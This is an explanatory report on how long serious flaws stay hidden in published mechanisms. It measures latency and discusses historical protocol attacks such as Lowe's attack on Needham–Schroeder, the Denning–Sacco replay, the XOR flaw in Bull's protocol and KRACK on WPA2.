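# How long serious flaws stay hidden in formal protocols, voting rules, auctions and AI goal specifications

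## What counts as a hidden flaw, and how its age is measured

A mechanism proposal is an exact set of rules for machines or people, published with a claim about what the rules achieve. An authentication protocol is a fixed exchange of messages that lets two computers on a network verify each other's identity. A voting rule turns ballots into a winner or a set of seats. An auction uses bids to determine who gets the goods and what each bidder pays. A matching procedure pairs members of two groups, such as pupils and schools, according to their preferences and without prices. A goal specification for an AI system, such as a reward function or a written set of principles, fits the definition more loosely, but it is also a text from which people expect certain behaviour to follow.

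Most of these rules fit on a page or two, but their errors can take years to surface. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham report that a typical authentication protocol has only two to five messages, yet people routinely find bugs in well-known protocols years after publication. They blame a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will. In auctions, bidders can make money by exploiting a loophole. A voting rule can fail on an unusual set of ballots even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

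### Properties, threat models and proofs

A property is a precise statement of something the designers want the rules to guarantee. Paulson (2001), in *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols*, describes two properties of protocols. Secrecy means that a spy cannot read messages intended for others, and authenticity means that a message that appears to come from Alice did come from her, exactly as she sent it. For a voting rule, a typical property is that getting more votes never makes a winning candidate lose. Writing a property down is itself hard, and Paulson treats the question of what a protocol should achieve as a separate difficulty from the huge number of messages an attacker could send.

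A threat model is a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker can do and who the attacker may be. The usual one for protocols today is the Dolev–Yao model. *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) describes its intruder, who can copy, reroute, delete and create messages and has the identity of an ordinary user, but cannot guess secret random numbers or break the encryption. Early designers left many of these assumptions open. In *Protocol Analysis, Composability and Computation*, Anderson and Bond recall the questions that arose when researchers began finding fault with published protocols: whether a protocol should resist insiders as well as outsiders, whether it had to survive a user who carelessly let a clock run slow, and whether blocking the service counted as a successful attack or only impersonation did. Auctions and matching procedures rest on similar assumptions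 about what participants know of one another, whether they may collude, and whether one person can enter under several names.

A proof deduces a property from stated assumptions, so its conclusion is conditional on them. In *Security Science (SecSci)*, Pavlovic and Seidel (2025) write that engineered systems in general guarantee some function provided that their environment satisfies some assumptions. A bridge builder's environment is passive, and the assumptions about it stay true for a while, but Pavlovic and Seidel argue that in security the environment actively works to make the assumptions false.

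Rules are strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting what they want. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction of a single item in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 100 to Ana. If the best rival bid is 80, an honest bid of 100 wins the item for 80, a gain of 20. Any other winning bid gets her the same price, and a bid of 70 loses the item. If the best rival bid is 120, an honest bid loses and she pays nothing. She could win only by bidding above 120, which would leave her 20 worse off. Ana's bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays, so she has no reason to bid anything other than her true value. The proof covers only bidders acting alone, so it remains correct even though two bidders can gain at the seller's expense by agreeing beforehand that one of them will bid low.

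### Design flaws, proof errors and software bugs

A design flaw is in the rules themselves, so an intended property fails even when everyone who should follow the rules does so exactly. A proof error is in the argument for the rules. Either a step does not follow or the proof covers something other than the published design, but the rules may still be sound. A software bug is in the program that carries out the rules. Paulson proved that a fairly abstract version of TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, is correct, but he notes that many broken implementations of TLS exist.

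The rest of this report is about design flaws and proof errors. It includes software bugs mainly because researchers have measured their ages far more thoroughly than those of design flaws, and most of the measurement problems are the same.

A serious flaw is a case, allowed by the published rules, that violates a property the authors claimed or plainly intended. A wrong proof of a true claim is an error but not a serious flaw. Being slow or expensive to run is not a serious flaw either.

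Requiring that the published rules allow the case excludes impossible attacks. Paulson complains that security researchers prize new attacks so highly that some of them publish impossible ones. He has seen "attacks" that put two random numbers into a field with room for one. At one conference a student presented an attack that put random junk in a timestamp field, where the timestamp check would almost certainly have rejected it. That attack was already in a database that researchers use to evaluate their tools. The words "plainly intended" leave more room for judgement. The sponsors of a voting reform, for example, may never have thought to promise that extra votes do no harm, but most would object if extra votes did.

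### Five dates

The history of a flaw has five dates, which writers often conflate. Publication is the day the rules appear in public. Adoption is the day somebody first relies on them, which may come years later or never. First private knowledge is the day anyone first notices the flaw, whether or not they tell anyone. First public demonstration is the day someone first shows the failing case publicly, so others can check it. Repair is the day corrected rules replace the faulty ones.

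Some people can know about a flaw long before the public does. Anderson and Bond describe banks that encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could give a limited service when the network was down. Nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number. Years later a thief worked this out, made cards carrying his own encrypted PIN and other people's account numbers, and stole a lot of money. Once in prison, he wrote a manual explaining the method. In software, a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, examined more than 200 "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the vendor. The average time from first private discovery to public disclosure was 6.9 years, according to Defense Daily's *RAND study finds zero day software vulnerabilities lifespan almost seven years*.

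Repair is often the hardest of the five to date precisely. Guttman, Liskov and Rowe note in *Security Goals and Evolving Standards* that when a flaw is found in a protocol standard already in use, the parties who depend on the standard may propose different fixes and argue over them. The repair may therefore have no single date.

From here on, latency means the time from a design's publication to the first public demonstration of its flaw. Choosing different start and end dates can change the result greatly, as an invented case shows. An economist publishes an auction rule in January 2001, and a government first uses it to sell radio licences in January 2006. In January 2010 a consultant works out how bidders can win licences cheaply by misreporting what they want, and shares the method only with paying clients. A graduate student publishes the same method in January 2013, and the government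 changes the rule in July 2014.

| Interval | Length |
| --- | --- |
| Publication to first public demonstration (latency) | 12 years |
| Publication to first private knowledge | 9 years |
| Adoption to first public demonstration | 7 years |
| First private knowledge to first public demonstration | 3 years |
| First public demonstration to repair | 18 months |

Someone who wanted to embarrass the economist would quote twelve years, and the government's press office would prefer eighteen months.

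Published research on software has exactly this problem, because different authors give the name "lifetime" to different intervals. In *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) a vulnerability's lifetime runs from disclosure to patch. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) it covers the period in which an attacker could exploit the hole, which the study estimates from the release of the first affected version to the release of the patch. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, mean the time a vulnerability spends in the code, and they remark that finding the exact moment when it entered is particularly cumbersome. The intervals differ enormously in size. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, estimated in its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that a vulnerability typically goes undetected for 218 weeks and that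 a fix then takes 4.4 weeks, a ratio of about fifty to one. (GitHub warns that its method probably overstates the time undetected.)

The case for measuring from publication to public demonstration is mostly practical, because both events usually leave a dated document and the other events often leave no record. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected the open records on 3,758 software vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. They found a disclosure date for 98% and evidence of a patch for 15.7%, but they did not find the date the vendor learned of the problem for any of them.

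Even recorded dates can mislead. In 1,041 cases, the recorded date of exploitation was a day when a catalogue was listing or importing a backlog, so it reflected the catalogue's activity rather than the attack. In a first round of measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone had published exploit code. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore treat every accurate record as an upper bound, meaning that the event had happened by that date, and perhaps long before. Similarly, a latency shows how long a flaw stayed hidden from everyone at most, since someone may have known earlier and kept quiet, or published it somewhere nobody has looked.

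Dates taken from published papers leave less room for error, but they can still differ by a year. Gavin Lowe published his attack on the 1978 Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (1995), which makes the latency 17 years. Paulson dates the discovery to 1996, and *Using Rely/Guarantee to Pinpoint Assumptions underlying Security Protocols* (2023) gives the delay as 18 years.

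Latency also includes years when nobody had reason to look for a flaw, a problem that better records would not fix. If a rule sits unread in a journal for a decade and is found to be flawed within a month of its first use, its latency is about ten years, mostly because nobody was examining it. When a rule was adopted long after it was published, both dates are needed.

### Unbroken proposals and famous ones

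The latency of a proposal that nobody has broken cannot be measured yet. The proposal may have a flaw that will surface next year or in forty years, or it may have none. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because the waiting time is known only to be at least as long as the time since publication.

Leaving the censored cases out makes flaws look quick to surface. Suppose ten proposals appeared in 2015, and by 2025 researchers had broken four of them, after one, two, three and six years. The average latency of the four is three years. It would be a bad mistake to tell the designer of an eleventh proposal that three quiet years put it past the usual danger, since six of the ten have already gone ten years without a break. A better summary counts exposure. The four broken proposals stood for 12 years between them and the six survivors for 60, which makes four breaks in 72 proposal-years,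 or a little under 0.5% a month. That monthly chance, for a proposal not yet known to be broken, is the hazard rate. (A single figure assumes that the chance stays constant as a proposal ages, which is something to check.)

Real data sets also contain intervals with no known end. Threatpost's *Zero days have staying power* reports that 40% of the vulnerabilities in the RAND study were still not public when the study came out, so their time in hiding was still growing. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy find no record of a patch, they leave the interval open rather than entering a zero or concluding that no patch exists.

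Selection mostly has the opposite effect, making delays look longer. People retell the case of a protocol that stood for seventeen years because the long delay makes a good story. A scheme that somebody broke the week after it appeared is usually forgotten, often before anyone outside the field has heard of it. Anderson and Needham's observation concerns *well-known* protocols, and a protocol can become well known by going unbroken for a while. A list of famous flaws therefore over-represents long delays, so its average means little. The list also leaves out flaws that nobody has found, which may be the longest-lived of all. Lillian Ablon, the RAND study's lead author, stressed to Threatpost that the study did not rest on vulnerabilities already discovered, the kind of sample where this bias is worst.

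A few extreme cases can distort even a large and fairly complete sample. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite work by Householder and colleagues on 3,164 vulnerabilities with public exploit code, where the median time to publication of the exploit was 2 days and the mean was 91 days. Famous cases are good evidence of *how* a flaw can hide, but poor evidence of how long flaws usually stay hidden. Researchers can avoid this selection bias by listing proposals before anyone knows which will fail and then following all of them. This is possible for entrants to a public contest, such as the US government's competition for encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

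### When the assumptions change

Some failures occur only after one of the designers' assumptions has stopped being true, and people disagree about whether these are flaws. Anderson's chapter *Protocols*, in the textbook *Security Engineering*, gives an example from bank cards. The engineers who wrote the standards for magnetic strips and PINs in the early 1980s assumed that the strip data was not secret and that card equipment would be used only in trustworthy places, such as a cash machine or a teller's desk. They therefore encrypted the PIN when it left the PIN pad but sent the strip data unencrypted. Banks later added security codes to the strip because of forgery, and many kinds of shops began accepting debit cards at terminals. In 1993 the Netherlands had an epidemic of "phantom withdrawals". The culprit worked at a filling station near Utrecht, where he had tapped the line from the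 card reader and watched customers type their PINs.

One side holds that the engineers made no mistake, because they gave a conditional guarantee and the condition later stopped holding. The best-known dispute of this kind is over the protocols that Needham and Schroeder published in 1978. Anderson has some sympathy with this view in that case, and Paulson holds that the protocol Lowe attacked is correct by its own design criteria. Pavlovic and Seidel start from the same logic but conclude that every security claim has a lifetime. They describe protocols that expert committees scrutinised for years and standardised as secure, but that failed on deployment. In most of these cases, the proof of security and the proof of insecurity were both sound but concerned different models.

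Both sides reason correctly but disagree about what to count. If failures outside the stated assumptions are excluded, almost any design can be defended afterwards by reading its assumptions narrowly, and the record omits the people whose accounts the filling-station worker emptied. If these failures are counted without comment, the designers are blamed for a change in the world, and the latency includes years when the attack could not have happened. This report therefore counts such failures and states which assumption changed. It lists the bank-card standard as flawed, with a latency of roughly a decade and a note that the card reader had moved out of the bank. An assumption the designers never wrote down does not excuse them in this way, but the report still names it.

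## Authentication protocols and the attacker nobody modelled

In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, Needham and Schroeder (1978) proposed two protocols for two computers to check each other's identity. Other researchers later found a serious flaw in each. One became public in 1981, after three years, and the other in 1995, after seventeen. The protocols had the same authors, appeared in the same article and did nearly the same job, so reputation and readership can't easily explain the difference.

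### How a protocol proves identity

A computer on a network has access only to the messages that reach it, and anyone along the way can record them. Paulson gives the example of electronic car key fobs. The earliest fobs sent a secret code, and the car unlocked if the code matched its own copy. A thief could record the signal once and play it back at any time, which is called a replay attack.

A better design takes three messages. The fob asks the car to open. The car picks a new random number, encrypts it with a key that only the car and the fob hold, and sends it out. The fob decrypts the number and returns it. A recording of an earlier exchange won't open the car, because the car picks a different number each time. Cryptographers call a number used only once a nonce. A correct answer shows both that the fob holds the key and that it is answering now.

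The manufacturer gives the car and its fob the same key, but two strangers on a large network start with no shared key. Public-key encryption, which Diffie and Hellman proposed in 1976, removes the need for one by giving each user two keys. Bob publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can lock a message with Bob's public key, but only his secret key will open it.

The 1978 public-key protocol has seven messages. Four of them fetch public keys from a trusted server, and users who have already stored each other's keys can skip them. The other three authenticate the two users to each other. Na and Nb are nonces that Alice and Bob choose.

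| Message | Sender and recipient | Contents | Locked with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Alice to Bob | Na, Alice's name | Bob's public key |
| 2 | Bob to Alice | Na, Nb | Alice's public key |
| 3 | Alice to Bob | Nb | Bob's public key |

Message 1 delivers Alice's challenge, Na. It doesn't prove to Bob that Alice sent it, since anyone can encrypt a message with his public key and put her name in it. Bob returns Na in message 2, which proves to Alice that he is there, because only he could have decrypted message 1. He also adds his own challenge, Nb, which Alice returns in message 3. Since only she could have decrypted message 2, Bob concludes that he is talking to her, but this doesn't follow.

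Needham and Schroeder also needed the nonces to stay secret afterwards. Anyone can encrypt a message for Bob, so he needs a way to recognise Alice's later messages. One method they suggested was to number the blocks of the conversation starting from a nonce. An intruder who did not know the nonce could not work out the next number, so Bob would reject the intruder's forgeries.

### Lowe's attack and the repair

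The attack Lowe published requires a third user, Charlie, who has his own keys and can intercept messages. When Alice starts an ordinary run of the protocol with Charlie, he uses it to carry on a second run with Bob, in which he poses as Alice.

| Step | Place in the protocol | Sender and recipient | Contents | Locked with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Genuine run, message 1 | Alice to Charlie | Na, Alice's name | Charlie's public key |
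| 2 | False run, message 1 | Charlie, as Alice, to Bob | Na, Alice's name | Bob's public key |
| 3 | False run, message 2 | Bob to Alice, but Charlie intercepts it | Na, Nb | Alice's public key |
| 4 | Genuine run, message 2 | Charlie to Alice | The message from step 3, unopened | Alice's public key |
| 5 | Genuine run, message 3 | Alice to Charlie | Nb | Charlie's public key |
| 6 | False run, message 3 | Charlie, as Alice, to Bob | Nb | Bob's public key |

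In step 2 Charlie decrypts the message Alice sent him and encrypts its contents again for Bob. Only Alice can decrypt Bob's reply in step 3, so Charlie forwards it to her. She is expecting a message from Charlie that contains Na and a new nonce, encrypted with her public key, and Bob's reply matches that format. She decrypts it, mistakes Nb for Charlie's nonce and sends it back to him encrypted with his public key. Charlie can now decrypt Nb and use it to complete the run with Bob.

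Bob believes that Alice has opened a session with him, although she has never contacted him. Charlie did this without breaking the encryption, and Alice and Bob both followed the rules exactly. Charlie also knows both nonces, so he can forge later messages in the session. In Lowe's example, Bob is a bank, and Charlie sends it both nonces with an instruction to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

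In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe tested each direction of authentication separately with a model checker and found that only Bob can be deceived about who is on the other end. Paulson later proved that if Bob gets Nb back, Alice must have sent it to somebody. Bob can therefore conclude that she is present on the network, but she may have sent Nb to someone else.

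Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to message 2, which then contains Na, Nb and "Bob". In step 4 Alice opens the forwarded message expecting to find Charlie's name, finds Bob's, and stops. Charlie cannot change the name because he cannot open the message. He does not know Nb, so if he wrote a new message with his own name, he would have to use some other number, which Bob would reject.

The repair follows a design rule that Needham himself had helped to write. In *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, Abadi and Needham (1996) argued that a set of informal principles would have prevented a number of published errors. One of these, which Lowe quotes from a 1994 version, is that if the meaning of a message depends on who somebody is, the message should contain that person's name. Needham and Schroeder had used the same reasoning in their 1978 article, where they explained that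 the server's reply to Alice in their other protocol must contain Bob's name. Otherwise an intruder could alter her request, and she would unknowingly end up talking to someone else. They applied the principle to that message but not to another one a page later.

### The logic of 1989

Needham and Schroeder ended their article by warning that such protocols are prone to "extremely subtle errors" and asking for techniques to verify them. Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) provided one in *A Logic of Authentication*. Their formal system, now usually called BAN logic, is used to work out what each party to a protocol is entitled to believe after each message.

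The analyst first rewrites each message as a statement, because a string of encrypted numbers has no fixed meaning on its own, and lists what each party believes at the start. The analyst then applies a set of rules mechanically. Under the rule about message meaning, if Alice believes that only she and Bob know a secret, and she receives a message containing it, she can infer that Bob sent the message at some time. Under the rule about nonces, if the message also contains something Alice knows to be new, she can infer that Bob sent it recently and still believes it. Under a third rule, about trust, if Alice regards the server as an authority on keys, she may adopt its beliefs about keys.

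Before message 2 arrives, Alice believes that Na is new and is a secret between her and Bob. Burrows and colleagues translate the message as "Nb is a secret between Alice and Bob", with Na attached as proof of origin. Bob must have sent the message because it contains Na, and he must have sent it recently because Na is new. The logic therefore lets Alice conclude that Bob believes Nb is a secret between the two of them. Message 3 gives Bob the corresponding belief about Alice. At the end of the analysis, each party knows the other's public key and holds a secret that it believes the other regards as shared only by the two of them.

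The derivation is valid but relies on an assumption that is false whenever Charlie is present, so Lowe's description of it as an incorrect proof is inexact. The initial assumptions include Bob's belief that Nb is a secret between him and Alice, and step 5 of Lowe's attack makes that belief false. The logic could not detect this, and Burrows and colleagues stated plainly that they were not trying to detect the unauthorised release of secrets.

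The translation hid the problem a second time. The real message 2 contains two numbers and no names. In the translated version, Nb is a secret between Alice and Bob, so the analysts had already added to the formula the name that Lowe later added to the message. In the attack, Alice receives the same two numbers and takes them to come from Charlie. The real message allows that reading, but the formula excludes it because it names Bob.

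Two further simplifications hid the attack. Burrows and colleagues treated each protocol as a single sequence of steps and ignored concurrency, while Lowe's attack needs two runs at once. They also did not try to deal with untrustworthy participants because, as they argued when discussing another protocol, a malicious participant could hand his keys to a third party. That argument holds when Bob's partner is treacherous, since no exchange of messages can protect Bob from the person he has chosen to confide in. But in Lowe's attack, Bob thinks his partner is Alice, who is honest, and the traitor is someone he has no dealings with.

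The logic still had successes on its own terms. It exposed unstated assumptions about stale keys in both of the 1978 protocols. It also led Burrows and colleagues to two weaknesses in the 1987 draft of X.509, an international standard, and an intruder could exploit either one. A published proof may have discouraged further study of the public-key protocol, although there is no direct evidence that it did. Because the proof appeared in 1989, it could account for only the last six of the seventeen years that the flaw stayed hidden.

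### Needham's objection

Paulson knew Needham and recalls that he was "jolly annoyed" by Lowe's result, as were other senior researchers. Needham complained that the 1978 article states its assumptions near the beginning, and that the attack breaks one of them. Needham and Schroeder assumed an intruder who could alter, copy, replay and forge messages on every network path. But they offered their service to "principals that choose to communicate securely", where a principal is a person or program that takes part in the protocol. The intruder they described is an outsider. Alice would never start a run with him, so step 1 of the attack would not happen.

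In *Keynote Address*, a talk at a 1999 workshop, Needham (2000) recalled that people were assumed to be honest and programs correct, but that the environment was "thoroughly wicked".

This is a serious objection, because a designer who states the conditions of a guarantee and meets it under those conditions has done what he promised. The dates also support Needham, since the Dolev–Yao model, whose intruder is also an ordinary user, dates from 1983, five years after the protocol. Canetti, Meadows and Syverson note in *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols* that the model became so familiar that people sometimes assume Needham and Schroeder were designing for it and failed. Paulson's explanation is that Needham and Schroeder stated their assumptions in the article, but almost nobody seems to have noticed.

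The usual reply is that assuming every user is honest may suit a research laboratory, but people did not keep to that assumption as networks grew. When Lowe analysed the protocol, he could point to the growing commercial and financial use of the internet. A bank cannot choose customers who deal only with honest people. In the standard model, as Canetti and colleagues describe it, honest users cannot tell which other users are corrupt, so they cannot follow the 1978 assumption even if they want to.

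Paulson adds a point about who pays. He grants that someone careless enough to talk to the enemy cannot expect any guarantees. But the careless person here is Alice, and the person who loses his guarantee is Bob. Bob has to rely on Alice's being careful in all her other conversations, which is a stronger requirement than her being honest. The attack also works if Alice contacts a perfectly honest user whose secret key has been stolen. (Needham could answer that he and Schroeder had assumed a secure computer for every user, which rules out stolen keys too. That answer is correct about the article and no help to Bob.)

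A passage in the 1978 article itself raises more problems for the objection. Needham and Schroeder extended their protocols to a network with many authentication servers under different management, and considered what would happen if one was badly run. They required that a server have no effect, good or bad, on communication between the clients of other servers, so that a single "shoddy authenticator" could not upset the whole system. They expected outsiders to be wary of a shoddy server's clients, but clearly expected them to have some dealings with those clients.

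Suppose a badly run server gives out a crook's public key under the name of an honest firm. Alice and Bob are clients of well-run servers. When Alice contacts the firm, the crook answers. He needs only her routine reply in step 5 to pass as Alice to Bob, so being careful about what she says afterwards doesn't help. The badly run server has damaged communication between two clients of other servers, which the requirement was meant to prevent.

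Needham could still object that an attacker with a registered key is a dishonest principal, which the article excluded from the start. This objection holds for the basic setting, with one reliable server and honest users. It is much weaker for the large network that Needham and Schroeder went on to describe, where outsiders may be wary of an unreliable server's clients. They would have little reason to be wary if every registered user were honest.

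The latency also depends on the choice of assumptions. Someone who fully accepts the objection might start counting in 1983, when Dolev and Yao published a model in which the attack is possible, which gives twelve years instead of seventeen. That is still a long time for a six-message attack to go unnoticed, and researchers had a published analysis to check against for the last six of those years.

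The 1983 model has also had to change. Canetti and colleagues describe an attack on a very early version of SSL, the predecessor of today's web encryption. That version let computers choose weak encryption for some sessions, so an attacker could break a session's key while the session was still running, which the usual models didn't allow for. The attacker then opened a new session with the server in the client's name and asked for strong encryption. The server sent a challenge that only the real client could sign. The attacker passed it to the client, who signed it, thinking it was part of reconnecting the old session. As in Lowe's attack, an honest party answered a challenge from one session believing it belonged to another. Later versions of SSL fixed the flaw by making the signature cover all the earlier messages.

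### The flaw that took three years

In the other 1978 protocol, each user shares a long-term key with the server, and the server generates a new key, K, for each conversation. The protocol uses no public keys.

| Message | Sender and recipient | Contents | Locked with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Alice to server | Alice's name, Bob's name, Na | Nothing |
| 2 | Server to Alice | Na, Bob's name, K, and a sealed packet for Bob | Alice's long-term key |
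| 3 | Alice to Bob | The packet, containing K and Alice's name | Bob's long-term key |
| 4 | Bob to Alice | Nb | K |
| 5 | Alice to Bob | Nb minus one | K |

Alice finds her own nonce in message 2, so she knows that K is new. Bob can't tell whether K is new, because nothing in the packet he receives shows when the server sealed it.

Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco described the consequence in *Timestamps in key distribution protocols* (1981). Suppose an intruder records message 3 and later learns K, perhaps long after the conversation has ended. He resends the message to Bob, who decrypts it, finds a genuine key with Alice's name beside it, and sends a nonce encrypted with K as a test. The intruder knows K, so he passes. He can repeat this indefinitely because Bob cannot tell that the key is old. Burrows and colleagues cite an even worse case, which Bauer, Berson and Feiertag pointed out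 in 1983. A thief who steals Alice's *long-term* key can collect conversation keys for many of her correspondents and keep using them after she has changed the stolen key.

Denning and Sacco proposed putting the time into the server's messages, so that Bob could reject an old packet. Needham and Schroeder had avoided timestamps, which require a reliable clock across the whole network. In 1987, Schroeder, Gifford and Needham offered another solution in *Authentication Revisited*. According to Burrows and colleagues, the problem was that Bob never started an exchange with the server himself, and the new version let him do so. Kerberos, a login system developed at MIT, kept the basic 1978 design and added timestamps.

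Both flaws lie outside the original assumptions. Needham and Schroeder assumed that nobody could readily discover keys by trying them all or by breaking the cipher, and Canetti and colleagues list the safety of old conversation keys as one of two assumptions that later researchers dropped. Anderson and Bond doubt that the replay was an attack, because the inventors had claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders. That defence does not quite fit, since an outsider with an old key can carry out the attack. Yet the response to the two discoveries was very different. Burrows and colleagues, including Needham, called the assumption that Bob's key is new "dubious" and admitted that the designers had not realised they were making it.

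The replay flaw was easier to find partly because the 1978 article had already discussed replays. Needham and Schroeder wrote that Bob's position was "not so good" as Alice's, because he could not tell whether message 3 was a replay unless he remembered every key she had ever used. They added messages 4 and 5 for this reason, so a critical reader only had to ask whether those messages still worked if an old key had leaked. Nothing in the article's discussion of the public-key protocol prompted readers to consider what would happen to Bob if Alice talked to someone dishonest.

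A leaked conversation key was also easy to imagine. Canetti and colleagues explain that designers use a fresh key for each conversation partly so that the long-term keys are used less and are therefore less exposed. This design reflects the idea that conversation keys are the ones at risk. A dishonest colleague was just as possible in 1978, but nothing in the design would have made people think of one.

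The two attacks also differ in structure. Denning and Sacco's needs one recorded message and a single run, and a reader can find it by asking of each line in the printed protocol how the recipient knows that the message is new. Lowe's needs three users and two runs interleaved in the right order, so that the attacker can use an answer from one run to complete the other. A printed protocol shows only one run, so someone who checks it line by line, as Burrows and colleagues did with great care, will find nothing wrong with any line.

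Neglect is a less likely explanation than it may seem. Needham and Schroeder thank Ron Rivest, who co-invented the first working public-key cipher, among others for comments on drafts. Denning and Sacco examined public-key systems as well as shared-key ones, and Lowe credits them with noticing that the server in the public-key protocol might deliver old, compromised public keys. (Paulson credits Burrows and colleagues instead, which would date the discovery of this smaller flaw to 1989, eight years later.) So at least two groups of capable critics examined the protocol before Lowe did. Both were concerned with old messages and old keys, and both found the place where an old key could do harm. The three messages at the centre of the protocol all contain fresh nonces, so checking them for that kind of flaw would reveal nothing wrong.

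## Proofs that covered less than the proposal

The 1989 proof for the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol relied on an assumption that a dishonest participant could violate. Later researchers wrote stricter proofs, some of which a computer checked line by line, but flaws still went undetected. A proof can be correct in every step and still leave a proof gap, a difference between what the proof covers and what the proposal says or does. The gap may be an unstated assumption.

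### Ideal encryption in place of the real thing

John Bull, an engineer at the company APM, invented a protocol that hands out keys along a chain of any length. Alice contacts Bob, Bob contacts Charlie, and so on, each adding a name and a nonce to the request. The last person sends the request to a server. The server makes a fresh key for each pair of neighbours and returns a bundle of certificates, sealed packets that each contain one key. Bob has two neighbours, so he takes two certificates.

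In *Mechanized Proofs for a Recursive Authentication Protocol*, Paulson (1997) used the proof-checking program Isabelle to show that a key meant for two honest neighbours reaches nobody else, even if everyone else in the chain is dishonest. The work took about two weeks and improved the protocol. In Bull's version, Bob could tell his two certificates apart only by their order of arrival, so an intruder could swap them. Paulson added the other key-holder's name to each certificate, much as Lowe had added Bob's name to message 2. Bull and his colleague Dave Otway accepted the change.

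Paulson also replaced the encryption. Bull's server hid each key with exclusive-or (⊕), which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they agree. Applying the same string twice cancels it, so a random-looking string, called a pad, can hide a key from everyone who lacks the pad. Paulson later recalled that the designers chose this method to escape American export controls on encryption, and that he thought it rather silly. He had no way to reason about exclusive-or, so he assumed ideal encryption, which nobody can open without the right key.

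The real server used Bob's pad twice, once for each of his keys. Four-bit strings are enough to show the damage:

| Item | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Alice and Bob's key | 1010 |
| Bob and Charlie's key | 0110 |
| Bob's pad | 0011 |
| Alice and Bob's key under the pad, as sent | 1001 |
| Bob and Charlie's key under the pad, as sent | 0101 |

Charlie XORs the two strings he sees on the network, which cancels the pad and leaves 1001 ⊕ 0101 = 1100. He then XORs that result with the key he legitimately holds, 0110, and gets Alice and Bob's key, 1100 ⊕ 0110 = 1010. In a longer chain, he can repeat this pair by pair until he has every key.

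Peter Ryan and Steve Schneider found the attack and called it a cautionary tale in *An attack on a recursive authentication protocol* (1998). According to the Security Protocols Open Repository's *Bull's Authentication Protocol*, the protocol must keep each key secret even when other members of the chain are malicious. Charlie therefore breaks the property that Paulson had proved for the idealised version. To fix this, the server only has to compute a different pad for Bob's second key.

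Paulson wrote that the attack does not contradict his proofs, and he was right. The proofs assume ideal encryption, under which nobody learns anything by combining two encrypted messages, and exclusive-or with a repeated pad lacks that property. The error counts here as a design flaw because Bull's description of the protocol included the exclusive-or step, though some writers call it an implementation error. It stayed hidden only briefly, since Paulson's proof file, *HOL/Auth/Recur*, dates from December 1996 and his 1997 report already describes the attack.

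### The join between two sound proofs

Repeating a pad also broke the protection on Wi-Fi, thirteen years after engineers standardised it in 2004 as 802.11i, better known as WPA2. A four-message handshake gives a laptop and a router a fresh key. For each packet of data, the encryption method computes a pad from the key and a packet number, then combines the pad with the data by exclusive-or. The packet number starts at zero and goes up by one with each packet, so no pad should repeat.

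The router and the laptop exchange nonces in the first two messages of the handshake. Each then computes the key from both nonces and a secret they already share, such as one derived from the Wi-Fi password. Message 3 prompts the laptop to install the key, which means to start encrypting with it, and to set its packet number to zero. Message 4 confirms the installation. Radio messages often get lost, so a router that receives no confirmation sends message 3 again, and a laptop that follows the standard installs the key again.

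Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, explain how an attacker can exploit this.

1. The attacker sits between the two devices and blocks message 4.
2. The laptop has already installed the key, and it sends data with packet numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.
3. The router resends message 3, and the attacker passes it on.
4. The laptop reinstalls the same key, resets the packet number to zero and sends new data with the numbers 0, 1, 2 again.

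The attacker now has pairs of packets encrypted with the same pad. Combining the two packets in a pair cancels the pad, as it did for Charlie, so whatever the attacker can guess about one packet reveals part of the other. Under one of the standard's three encryption options, the attacker can also forge messages in both directions.

Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published this key-reinstallation attack, or KRACK, in 2017. In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005), Changhua He, Sundararajan and colleagues had formally proved that the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages and replays them. That conclusion stays true throughout the attack, because the attacker never learns the key and the laptop and router still agree on it. Secrecy doesn't depend on how often the laptop starts using the key, so a second copy of message 3 doesn't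 compromise it by giving the laptop a key it already has.

Other researchers had proved that the encryption method is secure as long as no packet number repeats under the same key. Joining the two results required showing that the handshake never causes a repeat, but it does. The cryptographer Matthew Green concluded in *Falling through the KRACKs* (Cryptography Engineering, 2017) that people had studied the handshake and the encryption separately, and that apparently nobody had looked closely at the two together.

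Green put much of the blame on the IEEE, the engineering body that wrote the standard in private meetings. Researchers could get a free copy only six months after publication, by which time manufacturers had built the design into their hardware. The standard also lacked a formal description of the handshake's states, so programmers had to work from scattered pseudocode. Cremers and colleagues suggest that WPA2 lacked analysis because several of its mechanisms share the same nonces and counters and interact in ways that are hard to predict, in a document of more than three thousand pages.

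The failure of the first repairs supports the technical explanation. Vanhoef and Piessens argued only informally that their proposed fix would work, and the IEEE adopted a slightly different one. A year later, in *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) bypassed both fixes, partly by exploiting a power-saving mode, and admitted that preventing key reinstallation was "harder than expected". By then everyone knew what to look for, so secrecy and paywalls can't explain that failure. In 2020 Cremers and colleagues built the first formal model detailed enough to show the attacks. They had to drop the assumption of perfect encryption, which Paulson had also made, and let the attacker exploit repeated nonces. They then proved that certain countermeasures keep the keys secret.

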